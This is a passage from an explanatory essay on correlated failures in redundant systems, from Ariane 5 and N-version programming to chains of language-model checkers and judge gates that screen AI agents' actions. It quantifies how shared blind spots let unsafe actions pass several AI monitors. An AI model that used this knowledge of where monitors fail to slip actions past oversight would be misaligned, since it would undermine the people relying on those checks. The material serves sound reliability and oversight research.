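If one failure in twenty has a shared cause, perhaps because the same program wrote both copies, the second copy reduces the risk by a factor of about 20 instead of 1,000. A third copy then adds almost no protection. More reliable disks also help less than they would if failures were independent. If *p* falls to a tenth of its value and β stays the same, the risk of losing both copies falls to about a tenth instead of a hundredth.

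Engineers cannot derive β from the model, so they have to estimate it from failure records or judgement. In the model, a shared cause always disables every copy, which is too pessimistic for some causes.

### Identical backups on Ariane 5

A design fault in identical copies corresponds to a β of 1. The European rocket Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems, computers that track a rocket's position and motion. They had the same hardware and software, and one was on standby in case the other failed. Part of the software, reused from the earlier Ariane 4, converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.

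Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4. On its first flight (flight 501, 4 June 1996), a value that depended on this speed became too large less than 40 seconds after lift-off. This shut down the standby computer and, a fraction of a second later, the active one. The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The main computer then treated the diagnostic data it received as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

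Shutting down a faulty computer is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, because the standby can take over. The designers had prepared for that kind of fault, but the standby gave no protection against a software fault.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

An obvious remedy is to have different people write each copy. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification without consulting each other. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Supporters expected separate teams to make different mistakes.

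Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They used 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program to read simulated radar echoes, evaluate 15 geometric conditions and decide whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing would not filter out the same faults from every program.

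Each program then ran on the same million test cases. The researchers compared its 241 results per case with those of a reference program and counted any difference as a failure. Six programs never failed, 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases, and the worst failed in 9,656 cases.

More than one program failed in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those cases. If the programs had failed independently, more than one would have failed in only about 127 cases, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that repeated the calculation. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large for chance to explain.

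In the published tables, two programs picked at random both failed in about 13 cases per million, compared with about 0.4 if they had failed independently. When one failed, the other also failed in about 1.8 percent of cases. Even this small overlap made joint failure some 36 times as likely as it would have been with independent failures.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but a computer's rounding makes their results differ in borderline cases. More than one programmer forgot, when checking whether three points lie on a line, that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. One of these programs failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another failed.

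In the preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities, so studying at the same university does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistake. They also suggest that compilers and tests catch careless slips more easily than subtle misconceptions. If so, testing improves each program but increases the proportion of remaining faults that are shared.

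### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, an advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered their criticisms point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment. They also pointed to a later NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities and a process close to the one their critics recommended. That study also found that the programs did not fail independently.

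The critics also said 200 acceptance tests were too few. But the students had already tested their own programs, and the average failure rate was 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in the only UCLA experiment with a comparable published figure. The UCLA experiment may have used deliberately difficult cases, however.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected to the experiment's definition of failure. He argued that a majority vote gives a wrong result only if most programs make the same error, whereas the experiment also counted cases in which they gave different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that cannot produce a result when it needs one has failed. The objection is even weaker for a go/no-go gate, because two checkers that both wrongly answer go have given the same wrong answer.

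Finally, the critics reported that identical faults were rare in their own experiment, where six programs contained 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of faults was identical. But different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the published papers did not report how often that happened.

I have found no good answer from the critics on the statistical point, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than its fame suggests. The programs all solved the same problem and were only a few hundred lines each, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson wrote that the result might not extend to other programs.

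Les Hatton, a software engineer, argued in 1997 that several versions are worth having even if their failures are dependent, because they should be compared with what the same effort would achieve on a single version. The data from the experiment partly support him. A majority vote among three of the 27 programs, picked at random, fails in about 37 cases per million, compared with about 702 for a single program. That is a 19-fold improvement, though independent failures would have given more than a 600-fold improvement.

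However, six of the 27 programs never failed, and any one of them would have been at least as good as any trio. But all 27 had passed their 200 tests, so nobody could have told at that point which six they were. Hatton's argument is therefore strongest when a buyer cannot identify the best version in advance.

### Why separate work still produces shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs' failures can be dependent even if the programmers never influence each other. They considered all the programs that people might write to a given specification. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the share of these programs that fail on it, which can be read as the input's difficulty.

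Pick two programs at random. On a particular input *x*, the chance that the first fails is θ(*x*). The second has the same chance, and because the choices were independent, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². The overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all the inputs that occur in use. By the definition of variance,

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Two randomly chosen programs will therefore fail together more often than independence predicts whenever some of these inputs are harder than others.

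Suppose that 10 percent of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail, and the other inputs cause no failures. The average failure rate is 0.10 × 0.5 = 5 percent, so if two randomly chosen programs failed independently, both would fail in 0.05² = 0.25 percent of cases. The actual figure is 0.10 × 0.5² = 2.5 percent, ten times as high. The difference of 2.25 percentage points equals the variance of the failure rate across inputs.

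If the first program fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the second program has a 50 percent chance of failing instead of 5 percent. This happens even though neither programmer copied the other, because the same input is hard for both.

In this example, majority voting would not help. On a hard input, each program is as likely to be wrong as right, and so is the majority of any odd number of them. The failure rate therefore stays at 5 percent with three programs or with 301. If 60 percent of programs failed on a hard input, adding more would make the majority wrong more often.

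Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a milder case, in which programs fail on an average of 2 in 10,000 inputs and no input causes more than a tenth of them to fail. Majority voting among five programs then reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if the programs failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the distribution of difficulty across inputs because hardly any measurements existed.

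Under the formula, variation in difficulty accounts for about 97 percent of the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's counts. The model does not distinguish between an input that is hard because of the geometry and one that is hard because all the programmers learned the same shortcut, since both causes raise θ(*x*). An average over many possible pairs is also a poor guide to any particular pair, whose two programs may fail on entirely different inputs.

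### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from the same population, so they find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. If method A has difficulty θ_A(*x*) and method B has difficulty θ_B(*x*), the chance that a program of each kind fails is

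average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance measures whether the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case the methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that each method has its own 10 percent of inputs on which half its programs fail. The result depends only on how far those two sets overlap:

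| Inputs that are hard for both methods | Joint failures |
|---|---|
| 10% (complete overlap) | 2.5% |
| 5% | 1.25% |
| 1% | 0.25%, the same as independence |
| None | 0% |

In all four rows, each program fails on 5 percent of inputs, so a company that compared the checkers only by their individual error rates could not tell the best pair from the worst.

Repeating a check in a different form can catch errors that repeating the same check would miss. In a database move, for example, one agent could compare row counts while another restores the backup and looks up 1,000 random customers. Row counts can match even when the backup is last week's copy, so two agents that both compared them could both approve it. The customer lookup can miss a few lost rows, which a row count can reveal.

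It is hard to prove that two methods have different weaknesses. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a pair fails together less than once in a billion cases would take about three billion tests without a joint failure. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the field and found clear evidence that diverse software versions improve reliability, but no agreement on how much.

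### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

Language models have made extra versions easy to produce, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used them to repeat the old experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original anti-missile specification to coding agents from five systems, running 23 models between them. Each combination wrote one program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Forty-eight passed 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random cases.

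In 429 cases, at least two programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The AI-written programs were generally reliable. Of the 48, 27 never failed, and the average across all of them was 387 failures per million cases, compared with 702 for the students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Shape of Code warns against concluding that AI programmers are better than people, because later experiments with human programmers also had lower error rates than Knight and Leveson's.

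Most of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake occurred in all three languages and in programs written by agents from several companies.

Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But the published counts imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that the worst program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for much of the average.

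Before voting, there were 387 failures on average, and the shared mistake accounted for about 157 of them. Voting removed almost all of the other 230 or so, which came mostly from faults that few programs had. Nearly all of the 131 failures that remained came from the shared mistake, so voting reduced its effect by only about a sixth.

The experiment used one specification, which has been public for decades, and only one program for each combination of agent, model and language. In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems, with three styles of instruction. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then compared which of the other tests each remaining program failed.

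They measured how much of the gain that independence would allow majority voting actually achieved. A value of 1 would mean all of it, and 0 none:

| How the versions were chosen | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All with one style of instruction | 0.41 | 0.42 |
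| With different styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most. Telling a model to reason step by step, or to be unconventional, made little difference. Even so, the mixed groups achieved less than half of the possible gain, and average reliability rose only from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five.

The failures of GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the least related of any pair, and groups drawn from these two models achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five. Pairs of weak models did badly, and one such pair was less reliable with five versions than its members were on average. No mixed group beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98 alone, while the most reliable pair reached 0.97.

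Counting different failure patterns can also exaggerate diversity. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. In a problem about connected values on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged.

The study used problems of medium difficulty and did not include the largest models, so its figures may not apply to today's best systems. Stronger models tended to share fewer failures with other models, but their own repeated attempts still failed together, so running one strong model five times is a poor substitute for five independent checks. Both experiments also tested models on writing programs, and their failures may overlap to a different degree when they judge somebody else's work.

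### When another safeguard adds danger

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that safeguards can cause accidents as well as fail to prevent them. Each one adds parts and connections to a system, and the operators may not foresee how these interact. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that the builders had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

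The political scientist Scott Sagan developed the argument in work on nuclear weapons and, in 2004, on guards at nuclear sites. An extra guard may stop an intruder, but may also be the insider who lets one in. People may also try less hard when they know there is a backup, and managers may take greater risks because they feel protected. For instance, a company might move its database on a busy evening because five agents now check the plan instead of two.

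Some invented figures can illustrate the effect of the added parts. Suppose a plan for the database is unsafe on one night in 100, and each checker independently misses one unsafe plan in ten. Suppose also that each checker can write to the database and has a 1 in 100,000 chance per night of damaging it by mistake.

| Checkers | Harm from missed faults, per million nights | Harm from the checkers, per million nights | Total |
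|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 1 | 40 | 41 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 50 | 50 |

Each new checker adds a tenth of the benefit of the last one but the same amount of danger, so a fourth checker does slightly more harm than good. If the checkers missed some of the same problems, each new one would add even less benefit.

Martin Landau, another political scientist, had defended duplication in 1969 against reformers who wanted to remove overlapping offices from government. He drew on von Neumann's idea that a system can be more reliable than its parts. He argued that an organisation with only one channel for each task looks efficient but has nothing to fall back on when that channel fails. Later researchers who studied aircraft carriers and other organisations with few accidents found that people there deliberately watched each other's work.

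The two sides disagree more about how often the principle's conditions hold than about the principle itself. Landau's argument depends on backups not failing together, and Perrow's and Sagan's warnings are most serious when a backup can interfere with what it protects. Software designers have some control over that interference. A checker that can read the database but not write to it can't corrupt it, which would eliminate most of the third column in the table. A faulty checker could still overload the server or block a safe move, but with read-only access, a fourth checker would probably be worth adding if it could detect something the other three could not.

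## How shared blind spots limit a chain of checkers

Eckhardt and Lee showed that two separately written programs fail together because some inputs are hard for both. Checkers in a chain also fail together, because some unsafe proposals are harder to recognise than others. Aksu's odds formula does not account for this, so every go adds the same amount of evidence. Jiangang Han, an independent researcher, corrected the formula in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, a July 2026 preprint about language-model checkers that must all accept an answer before a system returns it.

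### What gets past the early checks

Han gives each wrong proposal its own chance, α, of getting a go from a checker. A conversion script with an obvious error might have an α of 0.1, and one with a subtle error might have an α of 0.5. For any one script the verdicts are independent, so the script passes *k* checks with probability αᵏ. The chance that a randomly chosen faulty script passes *k* checks is therefore the average of αᵏ over all faulty scripts.

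Suppose that half of the faulty scripts have obvious faults, with an α of 0.1, and the other half have subtle faults, with an α of 0.5. One checker then passes 30 percent of the faulty scripts, two in a row pass 13 percent, and five pass 1.6 percent. If every faulty script had an α of 0.3, two checkers would pass 9 percent and five would pass 0.24 percent. The difference arises because each checker changes the mix that the next one receives. Out of 100 faulty scripts, the first checker passes 5 obvious ones and 25 subtle ones. Five out of six scripts that reach the second checker are therefore subtle, and it passes 43 percent of what it receives. Each later checker receives a harder group, because the earlier ones have removed more of the obvious faults.

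The correlation ρ between two verdicts on the same wrong proposal measures how strong this effect is. If ᾱ is the average of α,

ρ = (variance of α) / (ᾱ × (1 − ᾱ)).

The value of ρ is 0 if all wrong proposals are equally hard to recognise, and 1 if each one either always passes or never passes. In the example the variance is 0.04, so ρ = 0.04/0.21 ≈ 0.19. Once the first checker has approved a wrong proposal, the second also approves it with probability ᾱ + ρ(1 − ᾱ), which is again 43 percent.

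### Five checks and ten checks

In Han's main example, half of all proposals are sound before any check, a checker passes 30 percent of the wrong ones on average, and ρ is 0.3. The values of α follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, *a* and *b*. Here *a* is 0.7 and *b* is about 1.63. For this family ρ equals 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), and the average of αᵏ is a product of *k* factors:

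*a*/(*a* + *b*) × (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) × … × (*a* + *k* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + *k* − 1).

Each factor is the chance that a wrong proposal which has passed every earlier check also passes the next one. We assume for now that sound proposals always pass.

Of 1,000 proposals, all 500 sound ones pass the five checks, and so do about 25 of the 500 wrong ones. The chain's reliability, the share of passed proposals that are sound, is then about 500/525, or 95 percent. Aksu's formula, which assumes the checks are independent, gave 99.8 percent for the same five checks.

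| Number of checks | Chance that a surviving error passes the last of them | Reliability, correlation 0.3 | Reliability if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 74% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 86% | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

A company that relied on the last column would underestimate its failures by a factor of about 20 with five checks and about 3,000 with ten. Testing a single checker would not reveal the error, because the two columns agree for one check.

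With independent checkers, failures fall exponentially because each extra check misses 30 percent of the remaining errors. With correlated checkers, failures fall only as a power of *k*, the number of checks. An error with an α of 0.9 passes ten checks 35 percent of the time but almost never passes 100, while one with an α of 0.99 passes 100 checks 37 percent of the time. After *k* checks, the remaining errors are mostly those whose α is within about 1/*k* of 1. The share of errors with an α that high shrinks roughly in proportion to (1/*k*)ᵇ, so failures fall at about the same rate. A larger *b* means that nearly undetectable errors are rarer.

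With *b* at 1.63, doubling the length of a long chain cuts failures to about a third. If the checkers were independent, adding just one would achieve the same reduction. Under the formula with *b*, reaching 99.9 percent takes about 65 checks instead of the six needed with independent checkers, and reaching 99.99 percent takes about 270 instead of eight.

Correlation also changes how many checks are worth running. If a sound result is worth 1,000 times what a check costs, the best number is 6 with independent checkers and 15 in the correlated example. If it is worth a million times as much as a check costs, the best numbers are 12 and about 220. Each check is worth less when checkers are correlated, but so many errors remain that a long chain can still be worthwhile, at least if the checkers never reject sound proposals.

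### The ceiling

In the beta example every error can eventually be caught, even if it takes hundreds of checks. But suppose that the checkers never catch a share *s* of the errors, perhaps because the model behind them does not know that a certain field is obsolete. Those errors have an α of exactly 1 and pass any number of checks, so the average of αᵏ cannot fall below *s*. If *p* is the share of proposals that are sound before any check, the reliability cannot exceed

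*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *s*).

With even odds and a blind share of 10 percent, this is 0.5/0.55, or about 91 percent.

A chain can get close to its ceiling after only a few checks. Suppose each checker passes 22 percent of the errors outside the blind share, which comes to 30 percent of all errors on average once the blind share is included. Reliability is then 76.9 percent with one check, 87.4 percent with two, 90.1 percent with three and 90.9 percent with five, and further checks add almost nothing. Two fully independent checkers with the same average would reach 91.7 percent, which is more than a chain of any length could reach if its checkers shared this blind spot.

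The 91 percent figure depends on even starting odds that a plan is safe. If only one database plan in 100 is unsafe, about one in every 1,000 plans that pass even an endless chain will be unsafe. In both cases, the chain reduces the odds of failure by at most a factor of ten. The blind share limits a chain of checkers much as the β factor limits a set of backup copies.

Raising the ceiling requires a checker that catches part of the blind share. At even odds, a checker that caught half of it would raise the ceiling from 91 to 95 percent. Han recommends using a different model family, a different form of the material, or an outside source such as a test run by a tool. A different model alone may not be enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten language-model judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style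 or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

### When another check does harm

Real checkers also reject some sound proposals. Han therefore gives each sound proposal its own chance, here called τ, of getting a go. The reliability of the chain becomes

*p* × (average of τᵏ) / [*p* × (average of τᵏ) + (1 − *p*) × (average of αᵏ)].

Another check raises this figure only if the surviving sound proposals are more likely to pass it than the surviving wrong ones. That can stop being true, even when the checkers are better than chance on average.

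In Han's example the wrong proposals are the same as before, and a checker passes 67 percent of the sound ones on average. Starting from 500 proposals of each kind, the chain produces these results:

| Checks | Sound proposals that pass | Wrong proposals that pass | Reliability | Reliability if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 150 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 231 | 77 | 75.1% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 91 | 25 | 78.7% | 98.2% |
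| 10 | 28 | 9 | 75.1% | 99.97% |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 62.3% | almost 100% |

The fifth check passes 75.0 percent of the sound proposals that reach it and 74.2 percent of the wrong ones, so it still helps slightly. The sixth passes 76.5 percent of the sound ones and 77.7 percent of the wrong ones. From the sixth check on, each check removes a larger share of the sound proposals than of the wrong ones.

The reliability of a very long chain depends on the proposals that almost always pass. If wrong proposals of this kind are rarer than sound ones, reliability keeps rising towards 100 percent. If sound ones are rarer, as in the table, reliability eventually falls towards zero. If the two become rare at the same rate, it levels off.

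The example is rather extreme, because a company would probably have already abandoned a gate that blocked 82 percent of its sound proposals after five checks. But a chain of better checkers can also become less reliable after only a few checks. Suppose that each checker rejects only 5 percent of sound proposals, at random, and that the errors are the same as in the ceiling example, with a blind share of 10 percent. At even odds, reliability peaks at 88.9 percent with four checks, then drops to 85.7 percent with ten and 78.2 percent with twenty. After the fourth check, nearly all the remaining errors are undetectable, so further checks remove almost only sound proposals.

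In Han's formula, false no-gos lower the share of sound proposals among those that pass. Generating new proposals until one passes doesn't change that share if each new proposal is as likely to be sound as the last, so the formula doesn't support Han's claim that false no-gos only cause delay when the system can keep trying. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a limit for systems that generate many answers and submit one that a checker accepts. That limit also falls when the checker rejects more correct answers.

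*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports a related harm in models that judged their own answers and revised those they rejected. With a single self-check per round, the models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Because they rewrote rejected answers instead of just blocking them, the result does not test Han's formula.

### Measuring the correlation

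Han's measuring procedure has three steps:

1. Collect wrong proposals that the generator itself produced, on tasks with known answers.
2. Run the checker on each of them several times, with the model's random variation switched on, and count the gos.
3. Calculate the correlation from the counts.

A checker must be tested on errors the generator made, because it may be good at finding planted faults and still miss the ones this generator tends to make. Han cites a test by Ken Tsui (2025) in which 14 open models missed on average 64.5 percent of their own errors but caught the same errors when the text came from an outside source.

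Two verdicts per error are enough to estimate the correlation. Suppose the company runs the schema checker twice on each of 200 faulty scripts. It returns go both times for 30 scripts, once for 60 and never for 110. Of the 400 verdicts, 120 are go, so ᾱ is 0.30. Both verdicts are go for 15 percent of the scripts, compared with the 9 percent expected if the verdicts were independent. The correlation is (0.15 − 0.09)/(0.30 × 0.70) = 0.29.

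Ordinary operating logs aren't enough to measure shared blind spots, because they record only what the checkers accepted. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, of which 120 are actually good. Unless the reviewers err independently, their nominations alone are equally compatible with all, none or 120 of the 200 being good. Measuring shared blind spots therefore requires someone to find out which proposals were actually wrong.

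The correlation does not determine the ceiling. An average α of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3 fit Han's beta distribution, which has no ceiling below 100 percent. They also fit a case where the checkers never catch 11.4 percent of errors and pass 21 percent of the rest. Five checks give a reliability of 95.3 percent in the first case and 89.7 percent in the second. The most favourable distribution with the same average and correlation gives 98.0 percent. A correlation of 0.3 therefore rules out the 99.8 percent that independence predicts, whatever the distribution, but the 95.3 percent figure also depends on assuming a beta distribution.

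A company that plans a chain of five checks can avoid that choice by collecting five verdicts on each error and counting how often all five are go. Longer chains require extrapolation, and estimating the ceiling takes the most data. Han simulated two sets of errors, where a tenth of the errors had an α of 1 in the first set and 0.97 in the second. At even odds, the first set has a ceiling of 91 percent and the second has none. With five verdicts per error, the counts for the two sets were nearly identical, but with 50 they clearly differed. The difference matters little for a short chain, because an error with an α of 0.97 passes five checks 86 percent of the time.

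All of Han's tests used simulated data, with 4,000 errors in each. When the true correlation was 0.30, the estimate was 0.274 with two verdicts per error and 0.291 with ten. The simulations for the main example drew α from the same beta family that the estimates assumed, so they show that the calculation works but not that real checkers behave this way. The preprint has a single author and no sign of peer review, and it describes the measurement on real models as still in progress.

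The model also treats the checkers as interchangeable. This suits repeated runs of one AI model, but a chain of different AI models would need a separate α for each, and Han offers the simple formula only as a first approximation for such chains. The formula also assumes that earlier verdicts don't influence later checkers, which may not hold if the chain passes those verdicts along.

### What real verdicts show

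As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published results from running the whole procedure on real logs. Two papers from October 2026 test parts of the argument.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, examined 560 actions by AI agents that a gate should have blocked. Two Claude models, acting as judges, each missed 10.5 percent of them. If their misses had been independent, about 6 actions would have got past both judges, but 29 did. Han's formula gives a correlation of about 0.43. A third Claude model missed 17 percent of the 560 actions, but 26 of those 29. The actions that got past the first two judges were therefore much harder than average for the third to catch, as the theory predicts.

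By contrast, a set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4 percent of all the actions and 12 percent (7 of 59) of those that one of the judges had missed, which is close to what we would expect if the rules and that judge erred independently. These counts treat a referral to a human as a catch. The actions were written as test cases, with no attacker adapting to the gates, and Yang could not establish that the rules and the judges err independently.

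Iyengar used published verdicts by eight language-model judges and, like Han, gave each answer its own chance of acceptance. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The judges accepted 50.7 percent of the wrong answers on average, so if their errors were independent, five judges would all accept about 3.4 percent. Because most judges accepted each answer in that third, five judges picked at random, with repeats allowed, would all accept at least 8 percent.

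Iyengar's own comparison used majority votes instead of the all-must-agree rule. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7 to 53.4 percent for wrong answers and from 93.1 to 95.5 percent for correct ones, and the share of problems the system solved hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points. Repeating calls to the same judges helped on GPQA but not on MATH-500, so a correlation measured on one kind of task may not hold on another.

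### Silent checkers and checks at handoffs

Han models checkers that wrongly say go, whereas *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) studies checkers that may return no result but never certify anything false. The paper divides a task into small claims that are each true or false, and each checker tests whether a group of claims is consistent. Agents may also abstain, and messages may get lost.

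In the database move, a full rehearsal on a copy would be such a group check. If it succeeds, it confirms all the conditions it exercised, including any on which a single agent had abstained. If it fails, it identifies the faulty condition only when all the others are already known to be good. Some clusters of claims can stay unresolved however many rounds of messages the agents exchange, because each check in the cluster depends on the result of another. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik show how to add cross-checks that resolve small clusters of this kind.

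In this model, extra checks can only help, because a claim can change from unknown to known but never to a wrong value. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik state that their theory does not cover confidently wrong messages or correlated failures. The theory can therefore help a designer decide where to place a spare checker in case one crashes, but not how much to trust a series of "go" decisions.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, ask when a check between two agents is worth its share of a fixed budget. In their model, an agent retries a step once if the checker catches a failure. The checker misses every failure whose cause it shares with the agent. If 30 percent of failures have a shared cause, a checker that would otherwise catch 80 percent of failures catches 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent.

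Suppose an agent fails at a step 10 percent of the time when it can spend its whole budget on the work, and 15 percent when it has to save some for a checker and a second attempt. If the checker catches 56 percent of failures and the second attempt also fails 15 percent of the time, the checked step fails in 0.15 × 0.44 + 0.15 × 0.56 × 0.15 = 7.9 percent of cases, so the check is worth having. But if the checker shares the cause of 90 percent of failures, it catches only 8 percent of all failures, and the checked step fails 14 percent of the time. The company would then do better to spend the whole budget on the work, because the check uses up more than it is worth even if it never rejects a sound result.

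Anchan and Sen suggest that checks help more at handoffs between agents than inside one agent's run, because a checker with a fresh context may share fewer causes of failure than an agent reviewing its own long conversation. They present this as an untested hypothesis. Testing it would require giving a model the same checking instructions and the same work in both positions. Their experiment, on ledgers of 20 to 100 transactions, had no checkers. A series of agents that each handled five transactions beat a single agent at every length tested, which is evidence for dividing long work but not for checking it at handoffs.

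## How far AI checkers share errors and evidence

Han's formula depends on how strongly checkers' verdicts on wrong proposals are correlated, and Han's main example assumes a correlation of 0.3. Several groups have measured how far language models' errors overlap, mostly by giving many models the same questions. But checkers can also fail together because they read the same data. Two checkers running on very different models may both approve an unsafe action if they rely on the same outdated record.

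### When two models are both wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and about 14,000 questions and the other 349 models and about 12,000 questions. On the first, the models' wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, compared with the one third expected if models chose randomly among the three wrong answers. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent expected from random choices.

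Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs did, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

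Such agreement matters for a gate when the checker works out the answer itself and compares it with the proposal. If the schema agent maps an old field to the wrong new one and the checker makes the same mistake, the checker will approve the mapping. Kim and colleagues tested this arrangement by having one model grade the others against its own answers. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

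Goel and colleagues reached a similar result with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure adjusts for each model's accuracy and uses the probabilities each model assigns to all possible answers. More capable models again made more similar mistakes, and models acting as judges favoured models that resembled them. A company that upgrades both its proposing agent and its checker may therefore have fewer errors, but the checker may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

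### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent judges:

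*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ),

where *k* is the actual number of judges. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this gives 9/4.13 = 2.18. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so even an endless supply of similar judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones. When the same nine models chose the better of two answers, a task closer to checking, they were worth 2.0.

This effective number describes how much a vote gains from averaging. Under the all-must-agree rule, the relevant figure is how often all the judges are wrong on the same pair. The average judge was wrong on 32.5 percent of the sentence pairs, and all nine were wrong on 5.1 percent. Two independent judges with the average error rate would both be wrong on 10.5 percent, and three would all be wrong on 3.4 percent. By this count, the nine judges were equivalent to between two and three independent ones.

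The judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and wrong on 29 of those. Their accuracy when unanimous was 90.9 percent, compared with the 99.99 percent that Kohli calculated for nine independent judges. The majority was right on 72.0 percent of all pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the majority's accuracy and that expected from independent voting, even when they could use the correct answers.

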